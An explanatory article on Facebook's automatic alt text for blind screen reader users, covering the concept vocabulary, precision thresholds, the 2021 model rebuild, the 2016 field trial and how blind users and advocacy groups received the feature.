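# Automatic alt text on social platforms and how blind users received it

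## Screen readers, alt text and the images nobody described

Automatic alt text is a description of an image produced by computer vision software. It is mainly for people who are blind or have low vision and use a screen reader, which is software that turns what is on a screen into speech or braille. Screen readers include VoiceOver on Apple devices, TalkBack on Android phones, and JAWS and NVDA on Windows computers. A screen reader can read text aloud, but a photograph needs a text description. For most of the web's history, images had no description unless a person wrote one. Facebook began generating descriptions automatically in April 2016, and other companies built similar systems. Since then, researchers and blind users have been arguing about what these descriptions leave out and how they can mislead even when every word is accurate.

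### How a screen reader moves through a feed

Sighted people can scan a page and click anywhere, but screen reader users hear its elements one after another in a fixed order and cannot easily skip the irrelevant ones, as Voykinska, Azenkot and colleagues (2016) explain in *How Blind People Interact with Visual Content on Social Networking Services*. Social feeds are especially hard to use this way because they are dense with links and buttons and scroll endlessly. Many participants in the study preferred Facebook's simpler mobile site and opened it in a desktop browser, even though it lacked some of the main site's functions.

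When a screen reader reaches an image, it looks for the alt attribute, a short text in the page's HTML that stands in for the picture. The attribute entered the HTML 2.0 specification in 1995, originally for people whose browsers could not show images or who preferred not to load them. According to *It's almost like they're trying to hide it* (Gleason, Carrington and colleagues, 2019), the specifications first mentioned visually impaired users in late 1997, with HTML 4.0.

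If an image's alt attribute contains "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa", the screen reader speaks those words. If the image has no alt attribute, the screen reader says "image" or reads out the file name, as the web-testing site Unlighthouse notes in *Fix Missing Image Alt Text for Better Accessibility*. On Facebook before April 2016, a user typically heard the poster's name and the word "photo".

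An empty alt attribute, written as alt="", marks an image as decoration, so the screen reader skips it. This is right for an ornamental border, but on a holiday snapshot it is arguably worse than a missing attribute, because the listener never learns that there was a picture.

### Working out a photo from its surroundings

Voykinska and her co-authors surveyed 60 people in early 2015, all with little or no functional vision, and interviewed 11 of them. Seven interviewees and 52% of survey respondents tried to work out what their friends' photos showed, and liked or commented on them. One interviewee, Marcus, said that taking part in Facebook is "more about the photos" than anything else.

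Blind interviewees used the names in a picture's tags, the poster's caption, the location and other people's comments to guess what it showed. Marcus concluded that one photo came from his friends' trip to Mexico because its location tag was Mazatlán. Another interviewee, Darcy, got a photo from someone who hoped she would enjoy this picture of "Bill and I". Darcy had no idea what the picture showed, so she replied that as long as the two were together, she didn't care where they were.

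Some people had rules for responding to a picture they could not identify. One survey respondent considered a photo safe to like once it had more than 100 likes. When a friend's photo drew comments about a haircut, she added "new style ha!" When she couldn't tell from the comments what a photo showed, she wrote something like "nice pic".

Blind users could also ask a relative or friend nearby what an image showed, or ask the poster if the two were close, but asking was socially awkward. Lisa, another interviewee, turned such requests into a joke about not knowing what everyone was talking about. One respondent had found it useless to ask family and friends to describe their photos, because they usually ignored the request. *How blind people interact with visual content on social networking sites* (2016), which Wu of Facebook co-wrote, reports that people asked only very occasionally, since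 a request can be a burden. When neither guessing nor asking worked, many ignored the image, as often happened with screenshots of text and memes.

The people interviewed were probably those who coped best. The researchers chose frequent users for the interviews after a pilot study that had included people who could not set up an account. The findings are therefore better evidence of what a determined user could manage than of what most blind people experienced.

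Voykinska and colleagues concluded that knowing what a photo contains is important but perhaps not the most important part of the exchange. Who posted it, who is in it, where they were and how others reacted were all fundamental. This is a problem for any automatic system, because software that analyzes only the pixels has access to very little of that information.

### How many images had no description

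By April 2016, people were uploading more than 2 billion photos a day across Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, according to Wu. Twitter began as a text service, but more than a quarter of English tweets in June 2015 contained an image, according to earlier research that Gleason and colleagues cite. Twitter offered no way to attach a description at the time, and the text of only 11.2% of those tweets would have described the image well.

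Twitter added an optional description field for images in March 2016, as the accessibility specialist Roselli (2016) recorded in *Twitter Has Alt Text! (with some caveats)*. To measure how often people used it, Gleason's team collected 9.2 million public tweets over five days in June 2018. Of these, 1.09 million had at least one image, and only 1,144 of those, or 0.1%, had a description. Some of the descriptions were just web addresses. Excluding these and retweets, the rate was 0.06%.

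Alt text was rare even on famous accounts with professional staff. Of the 50 most-followed Twitter accounts, three had ever used the alt text field: Bill Gates, BBC Breaking News and Twitter itself.

The team also rebuilt one day of the timelines of 94 Twitter users who identified themselves as blind or visually impaired, because a random sample of tweets doesn't reflect what any one person reads. On average, 4.6% of the photo tweets in these timelines had descriptions, and the median was 2.0%. Although more than nine in ten photo tweets still lacked a description, this was far above the general rate, perhaps because these users belonged to communities that knew about the description field, or avoided accounts that never used it.

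The researchers rated 83.4% of the human-written descriptions in their English sample as high quality. The main problem was missing descriptions. Even people who had switched the feature on described only about half of their images. In interviews, they said they forgot, lacked time or didn't know what to write.

Later counts are higher, but they measure different things. *Alt-Text with Context* (Srivatsan, Florez and colleagues, 2023) found that as many as 98% of images on Twitter still lacked alt text after the field had become widely available. *Image descriptions on Bluesky* (2025), a post on the blog Digital Seams, examined about 2.85 million image posts from one week in July 2025 on Bluesky, a newer but similar network, and found descriptions on 19.9%. The figure ranges from 18.6% to 21.5% depending on how bots and duplicates are counted. Bluesky shows the description option more prominently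 than Twitter did in 2018, and it has a setting that requires alt text before posting. It may also attract people who were already more inclined to write descriptions, so these features may not explain the whole difference.

The accessibility organisation WebAIM (2025) runs an automated checker over the home pages of the top million websites every year. The share of images with no alt attribute fell from 33.6% in the first round (WebAIM, 2019) to 18.5% in 2025. But the average home page went from 36.7 images to 58.6 over the same period, so the number of images per page with no alt attribute fell only slightly, from 12.3 to about 11.

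The 2026 results look much the same. Wissiak reports in *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* that 53.1% of home pages had at least one image without alt text, down from 55.5% the year before. The average page in 2026 had 66.6 images. Lancaster and Cutmore (2026) report in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* that more than one image in four had alt text that was missing, repetitive or questionable (such as the word "graphic" or a file name).

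The WebAIM figures probably make the web look more accessible than it is. The checker can detect a missing attribute, but it can't verify that a plausible description is true, and it accepts alt="" even on images that aren't decorative. Also, web developers build home pages, and some of them have to follow accessibility rules. People posting pictures from their phones usually have no such rules and may never have heard of alt text.

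### Why people could not fill the gap

If describing a photo takes thirty seconds, describing 2 billion photos a day would take almost 17 million hours of work, or about two million people working eight-hour shifts. The real need was much smaller because most of those photos would never reach a blind person, but nobody could tell in advance which ones would.

*What's in an ALT Tag?* (Muehlbradt and Kane, 2022) reviews a series of attempts to organise human help for blind people. One system let them ask their friends visual questions online, but they preferred not to use it because they did not want to demand their friends' effort and attention. This was a loss, since friends' answers often contain personal context that a stranger could not supply.

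Asking strangers to describe images brought other problems. A service called VizWiz let a blind person send a question about an image to crowd workers, people who do small tasks online, and get answers in close to real time. Such systems can give more accurate answers than software, but they are expensive, and asking the questions takes the blind user considerable effort. Workers are not always available, and they may misunderstand the task, do it carelessly, or see private things in the photos. Volunteers cost less but have no training in describing images. Trained professionals are available by video call, but they are too expensive to use for a feed of holiday pictures.

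*Twitter A11y*, a browser extension by Gleason, Pavel and colleagues, first tried automatic methods, such as reading the text in screenshots. These raised the share of images with alt text in the timelines of 50 blind users from 2.6% to 25.6%. Crowd workers handled the remaining three quarters, which is workable for a research prototype but not for a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

### Two ways for a machine to be wrong

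Software can describe any number of photos, but it makes errors of its own. Early systems used a list of concepts, which were things, scenes or properties that a model learned to detect, such as "tree" or "outdoor". The model scored each concept for each photo, and the system left out any concept that scored below a confidence threshold the designers had chosen.

Suppose we test the system on a large collection that includes 100 photos with a bicycle. It flags 50 photos as containing a bicycle, and 45 of those do.

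- **Precision** is the share of the system's claims that are right: 45 out of 50, or 0.90.
- **Recall** is the share of the real bicycles that it names: 45 out of 100, or 0.45.

The system is therefore right nine times in ten when it applies the label "bicycle", but it misses more than half of the bicycles. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the 55 it missed but would usually add false alarms, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide which error is worse.

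Coverage is the share of all images that receive any description. It can be high even when recall is poor. If a system describes 100 photos of bicycles only as "outdoor", all 100 count as covered, even though the listener never hears about a bicycle.

When the system names a bicycle that isn't there, the listener can check that claim against the post's caption and comments. This safeguard is weak because users place a lot of trust in image descriptions. Muehlbradt and Kane cite research in which blind users filled in details to reconcile a description with a context it did not fit. An omission gives the listener no claim to check, because a description that leaves out the bicycle sounds the same as a description of a photo without one.

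Recall doesn't capture all omissions either, because it covers only the concepts on the list. Suppose a friend posts a photo to show off the plaster cast on a broken arm, and "plaster cast" isn't on the list. The listener hears "one person, smiling, indoor", which is correct but leaves out the reason for the photo, and this omission doesn't lower the measured recall.

Facebook began rolling out automatic alt text to screen reader users in April 2016. By 2019, Instagram was also tagging uploaded images automatically, according to Gleason and colleagues. Srivatsan and colleagues report that by 2021 Facebook's descriptions also included position, count and size. By 2026, blind users were increasingly turning to ChatGPT, Seeing AI and Be My AI for descriptions on demand, as Bhansali, Ashok and Lee (2026) report in *MemeBuddy*.

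## How Facebook turned a photo into a list of tags

Facebook's automatic alt text, or AAT, began as a feature of the iPhone app for English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Wu, Pique and Wieland, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Help Blind People 'See' Facebook*, gave an example of what a VoiceOver user might hear while swiping past a photo: "Image may contain three people, smiling, outdoors." Facebook's recognition software already processed every uploaded photo. But Facebook generated alt text only for the photos that screen reader users viewed in its mobile apps, as project lead Shaomei Wu explained in AccessWorld's *What Facebook Wants You to Know about Automatic Alternative Text*.

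To produce the alt text, Facebook chose a list of concepts in advance, used a neural network to check each photo for them, and listed the ones it found in a set order. Details could be lost at any of these steps.

### Choosing about 100 concepts

Facebook built the vocabulary from a sample of its users' photos. Its paper *Automatic Alt-text* (2017) describes the process, and *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) retraces it. Thirty annotators looked at 200,000 randomly selected photos and chose three to ten prominent concepts for each. Facebook then ranked the concepts by frequency and kept the top 200 as candidates.

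Facebook removed 103 of the 200 concepts, leaving 97. Some of those removed had disputed definitions or were hard to define visually, including concepts of personal identity such as gender. Facebook also rejected adjectives that depend on context, such as "young" and "happy", and concepts that would be hard for an algorithm to learn, such as "landmark". It kept "smiling", presumably because a smile is visible, while happiness has to be inferred.

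Facebook's engineering post at the launch rounds the total to about 100. Its examples include beards, eyeglasses, snow, mountains, cars, boats, tennis, pizza and coffee, along with properties of the whole image such as "selfie" and "close-up". Wu's interview with AccessWorld adds sushi, golf, motorcycles, grass and shoes.

The recognition engine could already identify more than the concepts on this short list. According to the engineering post, it could detect the Eiffel Tower or tell that a photo featured skiing, and it could learn a new concept within minutes. The list was therefore short mostly because Facebook was willing to have only some concepts read aloud.

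Ranking by frequency is a sensible way to say something about many photos with few words, but it favours what photos have in common over what makes any one of them worth posting. An annotator may well have chosen a plaster cast as prominent, but casts would also have had to appear in enough other photos to reach the top 200, as sky and trees easily do. The engineering post acknowledges part of this problem when it distinguishes recognising the salient things in an image from recognising what is most interesting about it. The annotators also chose what stood out to someone who could see the photo, which may not be what a blind friend of the poster would ask about first.

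### Setting the cut-off for each concept

The recognition engine was a deep convolutional neural network, which passes many small filters over an image. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and patches of colour, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a wheel or an eye. For tagging, the last layer produces a separate score for each concept, so one photo can score highly for "tree", "sky" and "smiling" at once.

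Facebook trained the network on millions of example images. Its accounts of the network's size differ. In the engineering post, the network has millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Wu, Pique and Wieland report billions.

The recognition model was less accurate on photos taken by people with visual impairments because it had learned from photos taken by sighted people, according to Wu's *Using AI to help people with visual impairments share images on Facebook* (2018).

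Facebook required a minimum precision of 0.8 for every concept, and some reached 0.99. At least 80% of the photos that AAT tagged with a boat, for example, had to contain one. Developers usually meet such a requirement by running the network on photos whose contents are already known, then setting each concept's confidence threshold at the lowest score where the tags are right often enough.

Here is how this might work for "boat", with invented numbers, in a test collection that includes 100 photos of boats:

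| Confidence threshold | Photos tagged "boat" | Correct tags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 125 | 90 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

A threshold of 0.3 finds 90 of the 100 boats but fails Facebook's precision requirement. A threshold of 0.5 just meets it. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts false detections from 20 to 2 but increases missed boats from 20 to 62.

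Facebook accepted this drawback because of feedback from users. Schiller and Farivar (2017), in *Accessibility Research*, found through interviews and prototype tests that a wrong tag was often worse than a missing one. Their example is a friend's photo of a small woman, which the system tags as containing a child. A listener who knows the friend has no children might leave a comment that embarrasses them both. The team was also mindful that other companies' systems had labelled people as animals.

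This reasoning is sound for errors that lead to an awkward comment, but listeners are much less likely to notice a missing tag and complain about it. Still, Schiller and Farivar report that some users asked for better recall on the existing tags once AAT was running.

### Precision is not confidence

Writers on AAT often describe the 0.8 rule in a different way. Hanley and colleagues write that the algorithm had to be about 80% confident in a concept to display it. According to the blog post *AI for alt text* (2023), the model calculates the chance that each topic is present and includes those above 80%. Social Media Today applied the figure to the whole photo and reported that AAT generates no caption if accuracy falls below 80%.

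Facebook's engineering post gives 0.8 as a minimum precision, which is different from confidence. Confidence is the model's score for one concept in one photo, and the system has it when it writes the description. Precision is how often a concept's tag is correct across many photos, and measuring it requires someone to check those tags.

Confidence and precision are easy to confuse because Facebook used both. Wu told AccessWorld that the system filters candidate tags by their confidence, and this filtering had to meet the precision requirement.

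The difference affects how much a listener hears. In the boat example, a confidence threshold of 0.5 is enough to reach a precision of 0.8. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would fall between the last two rows of the table, with a precision of 0.90 to 0.95 and a recall between 0.38 and 0.54. The system would make fewer mistakes than Facebook's rule allows, but it would leave out many more boats.

The "80% confident" reading can also make individual tags seem more reliable than they are. Forty of the photos in the example score between 0.5 and 0.7, and only 26 of those contain a boat, so a tag in this range is right 65% of the time. Tags with higher scores bring the overall figure up to 80%. A listener hears the same word "boat" whether the score is 0.51 or 0.99.

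### The chance that a whole description is right

A precision of 0.8 sounds respectable for one tag, but most listeners will want to know whether they can believe the whole description. Suppose a description has five tags, each with a precision of 0.8, and the errors are independent. The chance that all five are correct is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

If each description had five tags, each with a precision of 0.8, and errors were independent, about two out of three descriptions would contain at least one false tag, and the average would be one false tag per description. All five tags would be correct in 77% of descriptions at a precision of 0.95 and in 95% at 0.99. For four out of five descriptions to be free of errors, each tag would need a precision of about 0.956.

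The 33% is a pessimistic estimate of how AAT performed. Facebook set 0.8 as the minimum precision, and easy, common concepts such as "outdoor" may have been well above it. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the system correctly tags "sky" in a landscape photo, it is probably right about "tree" and "outdoor" too, while in a photo of a forest mural in a waiting room, all three tags could be wrong. When errors cluster like this, more descriptions are entirely correct, but the incorrect ones contain more errors. Even if errors clustered perfectly, five tags with a precision of 0.8 would all be correct at most 80% of the time.

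Facebook's designers could reduce this risk by raising the thresholds or naming fewer things, but either change would make the description less informative. The calculation also counts only false tags, so a description containing only the word "outdoor" would very likely count as correct.

### From tags to a sentence

Facebook tested several ways of presenting the tags that passed, including sorting them by confidence and reading out a percentage with each one. After surveys and lab studies, it settled on always listing people first, then objects, then scenes.

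The description begins with "Image may contain" to warn that it could be wrong. It then gives the number of people, which the system estimates by counting faces, and whether they are smiling. The objects come next, starting with the one the model is most confident about. Settings and properties of the whole image, such as "indoor" or "selfie", come last.

To see the whole process, imagine a photo that a woman posts after a charity run. She and her sister grin at the camera in front of a tree, both wearing finishers' medals, and her sister has sunglasses on. Their father stands next to them with his back to the camera. A dog is half hidden behind his legs. The scores might look like this:

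| Concept | Confidence | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor | 0.97 | 0.60 | Kept as a scene |
| Smiling | 0.93 | 0.75 | Kept with the people |
| Sunglasses | 0.91 | 0.70 | Kept as an object |
| Sky | 0.88 | 0.55 | Kept as an object |
| Tree | 0.74 | 0.65 | Kept as an object |
| Dog | 0.58 | 0.70 | Dropped |
| Medal | none | none | Not in the vocabulary |

The system finds two faces, so it begins with "two people" and adds "smiling". It then lists sunglasses, sky and tree in order of confidence. "Outdoor" has the highest score but comes last because it is a scene tag. The result is the example from Facebook's engineering post: "Image may contain: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor."

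This description is accurate, but a friend who hears it can't tell that anyone ran a race. It leaves out the medals because, in this example, "medal" isn't in the system's vocabulary, and it leaves out the dog because the dog's score was too low. The system counts people by their faces, and the father's face isn't visible, so it reports "two people" in a photo of three.

The sentence also leaves out how the things it lists relate to each other, such as who is wearing the sunglasses or where the tree is. A photo of two tourists smiling beside a roadside rack of sunglasses could get the same description.

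These omissions need different remedies. Facebook could add "medal" to the vocabulary. It could also lower the threshold for "dog", though the system would then report dogs in some photos that have none. But better recognition alone would not tell the listener who is wearing the sunglasses, because a list of tags can't include that information. Facebook knew that other researchers were working on models that write full sentences, and was adding that ability to its own platform, but judged that such models were not yet accurate enough for photos as varied as its users'.

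Sorting objects by confidence also means that the objects the model recognises most easily come first, whether or not they matter. In the photo of the sisters, someone who swipes on after a few words will hear about the sunglasses and perhaps the sky.

### The 2021 rebuild

Facebook replaced the recognition model in January 2021. Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) attributes the first vocabulary's small size to the labour of labelling training images by hand. That can only be part of the explanation, since Facebook had removed more than half of its candidate concepts in 2016, many because of their meaning rather than the work of labelling them.

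The new model learned from billions of public Instagram images and the hashtags attached to them. This is called weakly supervised training, because nobody labels the images specifically for training and the existing labels are often unreliable. A photo with the hashtag "dog" probably shows a dog, but it might show a hot dog, and many photos of dogs lack the hashtag. With enough examples, a network can still learn what photos with the same hashtag usually have in common. *Every Picture Tells a Story*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the training set at 3.5 billion images and 17,000 hashtags, and identifies the models as ResNeXt, a type of convolutional network.

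Facebook used the trained network as a starting point for more specific tasks, rather than simply reading out the hashtags. This approach is known as transfer learning. A network that has already learned to pick out shapes, textures and objects from billions of images needs far fewer new examples to learn to recognise something specific, such as fried rice. Facebook used this method to recognise national monuments, types of food and selfies.

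It also sampled images from all parts of the world, used hashtags translated into many languages, and evaluated the concepts across gender, skin tone and age. As a result, the model could recognise weddings partly from traditional clothing in different countries, whereas a narrower training set might have led it to rely on white dresses.

By Facebook's count, the number of concepts rose from 100 to more than 1,200. Hanley and colleagues give the starting point as 200, which matches the number of candidates in 2016 before Facebook removed 103 of them. The new concepts included activities, kinds of animals and landmarks, which Facebook had left out of the first version. One of Facebook's examples is "May be a selfie of 2 people, outdoors, the Leaning Tower of Pisa."

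A model that scores the image as a whole can detect that a photo contains people, but not where they are or how many there are, however large its vocabulary. Facebook therefore trained a second model, an object detector called Faster R-CNN, to locate and count objects. It first proposes rectangular regions that are likely to contain something, then classifies what is in each region and adjusts the edges of the box. The number of boxes with a given label gives the number of objects, the coordinates of each box give the object's position, and the box's area shows how much of the picture the object takes up.

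With this information, AAT could report that two of the five people in a photo were in the centre and the other three near the edges, which suggests that the photo is mainly about the two. It could also report that a mountain dominated a picture with a small house at its foot. Wu had told AccessWorld years earlier that her team wanted users to be able to slide a finger across a photo and find the desks on the left and the window on the right. The 2021 version described some of a photo's layout in words when users asked for more detail.

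The default description remained a short list of tags. Facebook defended the plain phrasing as quick to understand and easy to translate. AAT started in English only. It worked in 29 languages by November 2018, according to Facebook (2018), and in 45 with the rebuild.

Facebook still prioritized precision over the number of concepts it could tag. It wrote that screen reader users had told it accuracy mattered most, and that it had deliberately left out concepts it couldn't identify reliably. It described the required precision only as high, so it isn't clear whether the 2016 minimum of 0.8 still applied.

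The new system could still leave out a lot. *AI for alt text* includes a later example, a photo of a snow-covered field lined with tall birches, which Facebook described as "May be an image of nature, sky and tree". Snow had been in the vocabulary since 2016. Unless Facebook had removed the word, a bigger vocabulary would not have helped, because either the model scored "snow" too low for the tag to pass or a later step left it out.

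*The Hidden Image Descriptions Making the Internet Accessible*, an article about alt text reposted by kestrell (2022), gives the other example. In the photo, President Joe Biden walks down the steps of a green helicopter while three men in uniform salute. Facebook's description was "May be an image of 5 people, people standing and outdoors." The vocabulary or the threshold could explain why the helicopter is missing. The salute is harder to describe because it connects the three men to Biden, and knowing where each person stands in the frame would not be enough to convey it.

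### How many photos received a description

At launch, AAT found at least one concept in more than 50% of the photos on Facebook. By 2018 it did so in about 75%, according to *Networking that Empowers Innovation* (Desai, 2018), a speech by Facebook's director of global public policy to the National Federation of the Blind.

| Date | Coverage | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | More than 50% | About 100 concepts |
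| 2018 | About 75% | More than 100 concepts |
| January 2021 | Higher, but Facebook gave no figure | More than 1,200 concepts |

Desai still described the vocabulary as "more than 100 concepts", so a much longer list probably doesn't explain the rise between 2016 and 2018. Facebook may have improved the model's recall or added a few concepts that apply to many photos. Desai did mention that Facebook extended AAT to recognise more actions, because survey respondents wanted to know what the people in photos were doing.

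Desai said people shared more than a billion photos a day on Facebook, so at 75% coverage AAT would have had no description for roughly 250 million of them. Most of those would never have reached a screen reader user, since by her count only a little over 100,000 people used a screen reader with Facebook on mobile devices.

These figures are a poor measure of quality, since a photo counts as covered even if its only tag is "outdoor". A company could push coverage close to 100% by adding a few very general concepts, without telling listeners much more. A more useful measure would be how often the description includes what the poster wanted people to see, but Facebook has published no such figure, and measuring it would require asking the posters.

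### What Meta uses now

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has not disclosed which model generates its automatic alt text in 2025 and 2026, how many concepts the system can recognise or what share of photos it covers. The January 2021 announcement remains the last detailed account. In February 2022, the European Blind Union was still describing the system from that announcement, with its 1,200 concepts and 45 languages.

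Facebook still appears to offer automatic alt text. An undated guide from the American Foundation for the Blind lists it among Facebook's accessibility features but warns that Facebook changes often. Meta's accessibility page, updated in June 2025, mentions alternative text without explaining how the company produces it.

Meta now publicizes other products. In *How We're Advancing Accessibility at Meta*, Williams (2025) announced that Meta's AI assistant could give people wearing the company's Ray-Ban glasses more detailed descriptions of what they were looking at, but did not mention automatic alt text. Meta hasn't revealed whether any of this newer software writes the alt text for photos in the Facebook feed.

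## Facebook's field trial and the response of blind users

Before launching AAT, Facebook tried it for two weeks on people who already used VoiceOver with its iPhone app. According to *Automatic Alt-text*, Facebook randomly assigned about 9,000 users to a test group, which heard the descriptions, or a control group, which did not. It surveyed both groups and recorded their activity on the site.

Schiller and Farivar explain that Facebook told people in the test group that it had switched on an experimental feature and asked for their consent. About 550 people who described themselves as blind or visually impaired answered the survey and had a chance to win one of ten $100 gift cards. Both groups got nearly the same questions, but the test group also got a few about AAT.

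### What the survey found

One question asked people to think of the last few photos they remembered from their News Feed and say how easy or hard it was to tell what the photos were about.

| Answer | With AAT | Without AAT |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely hard | 42% | 73% |
| Somewhat easy | 23% | 2% |
| All other answers (the remainder) | 35% | 25% |

The share answering "extremely hard" was 31 percentage points lower with AAT. If the 550 answers were split evenly between the groups, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But "extremely hard" was still the most common answer among people who had AAT, since no other answer could have exceeded 35%.

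Facebook also asked people in the test group who confirmed hearing a description how they felt afterward. They could choose any number of words from a randomly ordered list or write their own. The most popular choices were "happy" (29%), "surprised" (26%) and "impressed" (25%). These are pleasant reactions, but fewer than a third of respondents chose any one of them, and surprise tends to wear off.

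The test group was also more likely to like or react to photos, to find Facebook useful and to think that it cared about accessibility. Schiller and Farivar don't say how large these differences were. Even a large increase in likes would be hard to interpret, because blind users were already liking photos they couldn't identify, and hearing "three people, smiling" may simply have made them feel safer liking a photo. Wu told AccessWorld that an earlier Facebook study had found that people with screen readers posted, commented and liked photos as much as everyone else.

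Almost all respondents suggested improvements. The most common request, from 29%, was for AAT to read out text in images, and 26% wanted more detail about the people. Others asked for a larger vocabulary, better recall, and more languages and platforms.

These requests were mostly about omissions, although Facebook's earlier interviews had led it to worry more about false tags. False tags may not have been rare, though, since a listener often has no way to notice one. Unread text was an unusually easy omission to notice because a user who heard AAT say "Image may contain text" knew that the picture had words the phone wasn't reading.

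### What the trial could and could not show

The control group heard only the poster's name and the word "photo", which was all Facebook had offered until then, according to Wu and colleagues. The trial is therefore good evidence that a few tags are better than no description, but it can't show whether they are better than another kind of description. AccessWorld reports that AAT replaced a Facebook feature called the Dynamic Alt Text Generator, which built a caption from the information the poster had supplied. Comparing AAT with that feature would have shown how much computer vision added.

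The test group also knew it had a new feature, and people who have just learned that a company built something for them may be generous when the company asks for their opinion. This matters most for the question about whether Facebook cared about accessibility, because the notice could have improved the answers even if the descriptions were useless. Facebook could have reduced the problem by giving the control group a minor accessibility feature and a similar notice.

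Another weakness is that only 550 of the 9,000 people in the trial, about 6%, answered the survey. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but the people who chose to respond may still differ. Perhaps those who liked AAT were more likely to answer.

Selective responses could easily have exaggerated the benefit of AAT, but they probably don't account for all of it. Suppose AAT made no difference and 73% of each group really found photos extremely hard to make out. For only 42% of the test group's respondents to report this, people who didn't find photos extremely hard would have to be nearly four times as likely to respond as people who did, with no such imbalance in the control group.

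The most serious gap is that Facebook asked people how easy it was to tell what photos were about but didn't check whether they had understood them correctly. In the earlier example of the two sisters after a charity run, a friend who heard AAT's list of tags might find the photo somewhat easy to understand and never learn about the race. The survey would still count that friend's answer in AAT's favour.

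A better test would be to ask listeners what they thought a photo showed and why the friend had posted it, then compare their answers with the poster's. Without this comparison, a description that sounds complete can score higher than one with obvious gaps.

Facebook used its research to decide when to launch AAT. Matt King, a blind engineer on its accessibility team, wrote that the data suggested AAT could be valuable even with few concepts and no text recognition, and that Facebook leaned toward "some value is better than no value". He was commenting on *Facebook Now Providing Automatically Generated Photo Descriptions to Blind and Low Vision* (2016), an article on AppleVis, a site for blind and low-vision users of Apple products.

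The trial was well suited to that decision. It provides much less evidence on whether automatic alt text achieved the aim Wu and colleagues announced at the launch, to help blind people "experience Facebook the same way others enjoy it".

### First reactions from blind users

King was replying to a thread of more than 40 comments. Many were from people trying to get the feature to work, and most of those who had it were pleased. After a big game, Joe heard a basketball court and a national champions banner described and thought it was "pretty cool". Bryan McGlashan felt he now knew what people were liking. Another user, TJT 2001, had deleted a Facebook account because too many photos lacked adequate descriptions, and was thinking of opening a new one.

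A commenter called DPinWI was probably in the trial, since they had AAT for a couple of weeks before the launch and filled in a survey. DPinWI liked it but found descriptions such as "four people smiling" too vague, and wanted it to read out text in photos and identify the people. These were also the two most common requests in Facebook's survey. DPinWI guessed that Facebook "must have opted me in", so they apparently did not clearly remember the request for consent.

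Several commenters knew what their descriptions had left out:

- One user's photo included a guide dog, but AAT mentioned only one person, clouds, sky and nature. Wu had given "dog" as an example of a tag, so the model may have scored this one too low.
- Kathy Blackburn checked five new photos from Seedlings Braille Books for Children. AAT described four of them only as "Image may contain text" and had no description for the fifth.
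- Jessica, who has some vision and uses a screen magnifier alongside VoiceOver, saw a friend's "stunning shot of a dolphin in mid-jump". AAT's description was "Image may contain ocean".

Jessica could see the dolphin, so she knew the description had left out the main subject of the photo. Someone with no vision would have heard an accurate description of the sea and had no reason to ask about the photo.

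Even so, most of these people were patient. Jessica and the owner of the guide dog both called AAT a good first step. Another commenter, Bingo Little, found the descriptions "not very informative really" but better than nothing. Much of the praise on AppleVis was for what people expected AAT to become. People who discuss new phone features on a specialist site within days of a launch are also probably more enthusiastic than most.

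Tasha Raella, a blind Facebook user, was much less patient in *Beyond Access*, written two weeks after the launch. The descriptions she had received included "Image may contain indoor" and "image may contain hat". She wrote that she was "still just as unable to comment meaningfully" on her friends' photos as before.

Raella attributed most blind users' excitement to "Model T syndrome", a term the assistive technology expert Chris Hofstader used in 2011, when blind users praised Google for an Android screen reader that couldn't handle web browsing. He compared this to applauding a carmaker for basing its new cars on the Ford Model T. Raella thought that people who are used to exclusion are grateful when a large company notices them at all, and that they may fear seeming ungrateful if they complain. Facebook's research had indicated that blind users would value AAT despite its rudimentary descriptions,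 a finding she called "disconcerting, but not surprising".

If she is right, some of the survey's results measure gratitude more than usefulness, especially the answers "happy" and "impressed" and the belief that Facebook cared. Her explanation fits the question about understanding photos less well. A respondent who was only being polite would be unlikely to choose "extremely hard", as 42% of the test group did, and almost everyone criticised something.

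### Awards and applause

Organisations praised AAT before the public had had much chance to use it. The American Foundation for the Blind published *Facebook Launches Its Own Approach to Making Photos Accessible to Blind Users* (2016) on launch day. In it, Lee Huffman, editor of the foundation's magazine AccessWorld, said that the feature helped blind people "more fully appreciate the power and joy of Facebook". Paul Schroeder, a vice president of the foundation, had told Mashable that AAT was part of a "tipping point with accessibility".

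The American Foundation for the Blind named Facebook, Microsoft and the disability rights advocate Haben Girma as winners of its 2018 Helen Keller Achievement Awards (*AFB Announces 2018 Helen Keller Achievement Award Winners*, 2017). The foundation praised Facebook for its broader work on inclusion and listed AAT among the company's recent projects, though Desai later described the honour as an award for AAT.

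The American Foundation for the Blind's praise may well have been sincere, but it wasn't an independent evaluation either. In 2015 the foundation had listed itself among the organisations working with Facebook on accessibility. At the award gala, Facebook's accessibility director, Jeff Wieland, said the foundation had "always been by our side as a partner", according to the foundation's transcript.

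The US Federal Communications Commission gave AAT one of its 2017 Chairman's Awards for Advancement in Accessibility. TV Tech's *Pai Honors Accessibility Communications Technology* says AAT was honored for enabling people "to understand the content in photos, drawings, charts and diagrams". This was a large exaggeration, because AAT had only about 100 concepts and could not explain a chart. When it launched, it couldn't even read out the labels. In Britain, AAT was also a finalist for an accessibility prize, according to AbilityNet's *Tech4Good Accessibility Award 2018*.

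The National Federation of the Blind also gave Facebook a friendly reception. When Desai spoke to its members in 2018, they cheered at the first mention of AAT and applauded its awards. The audience was a large group of blind people, but they may have been cheering Facebook's effort without finding AAT very useful. The federation's president, Mark Riccobono, welcomed Facebook's first appearance on its stage and hoped for a long relationship, but he did not assess AAT in his introduction.

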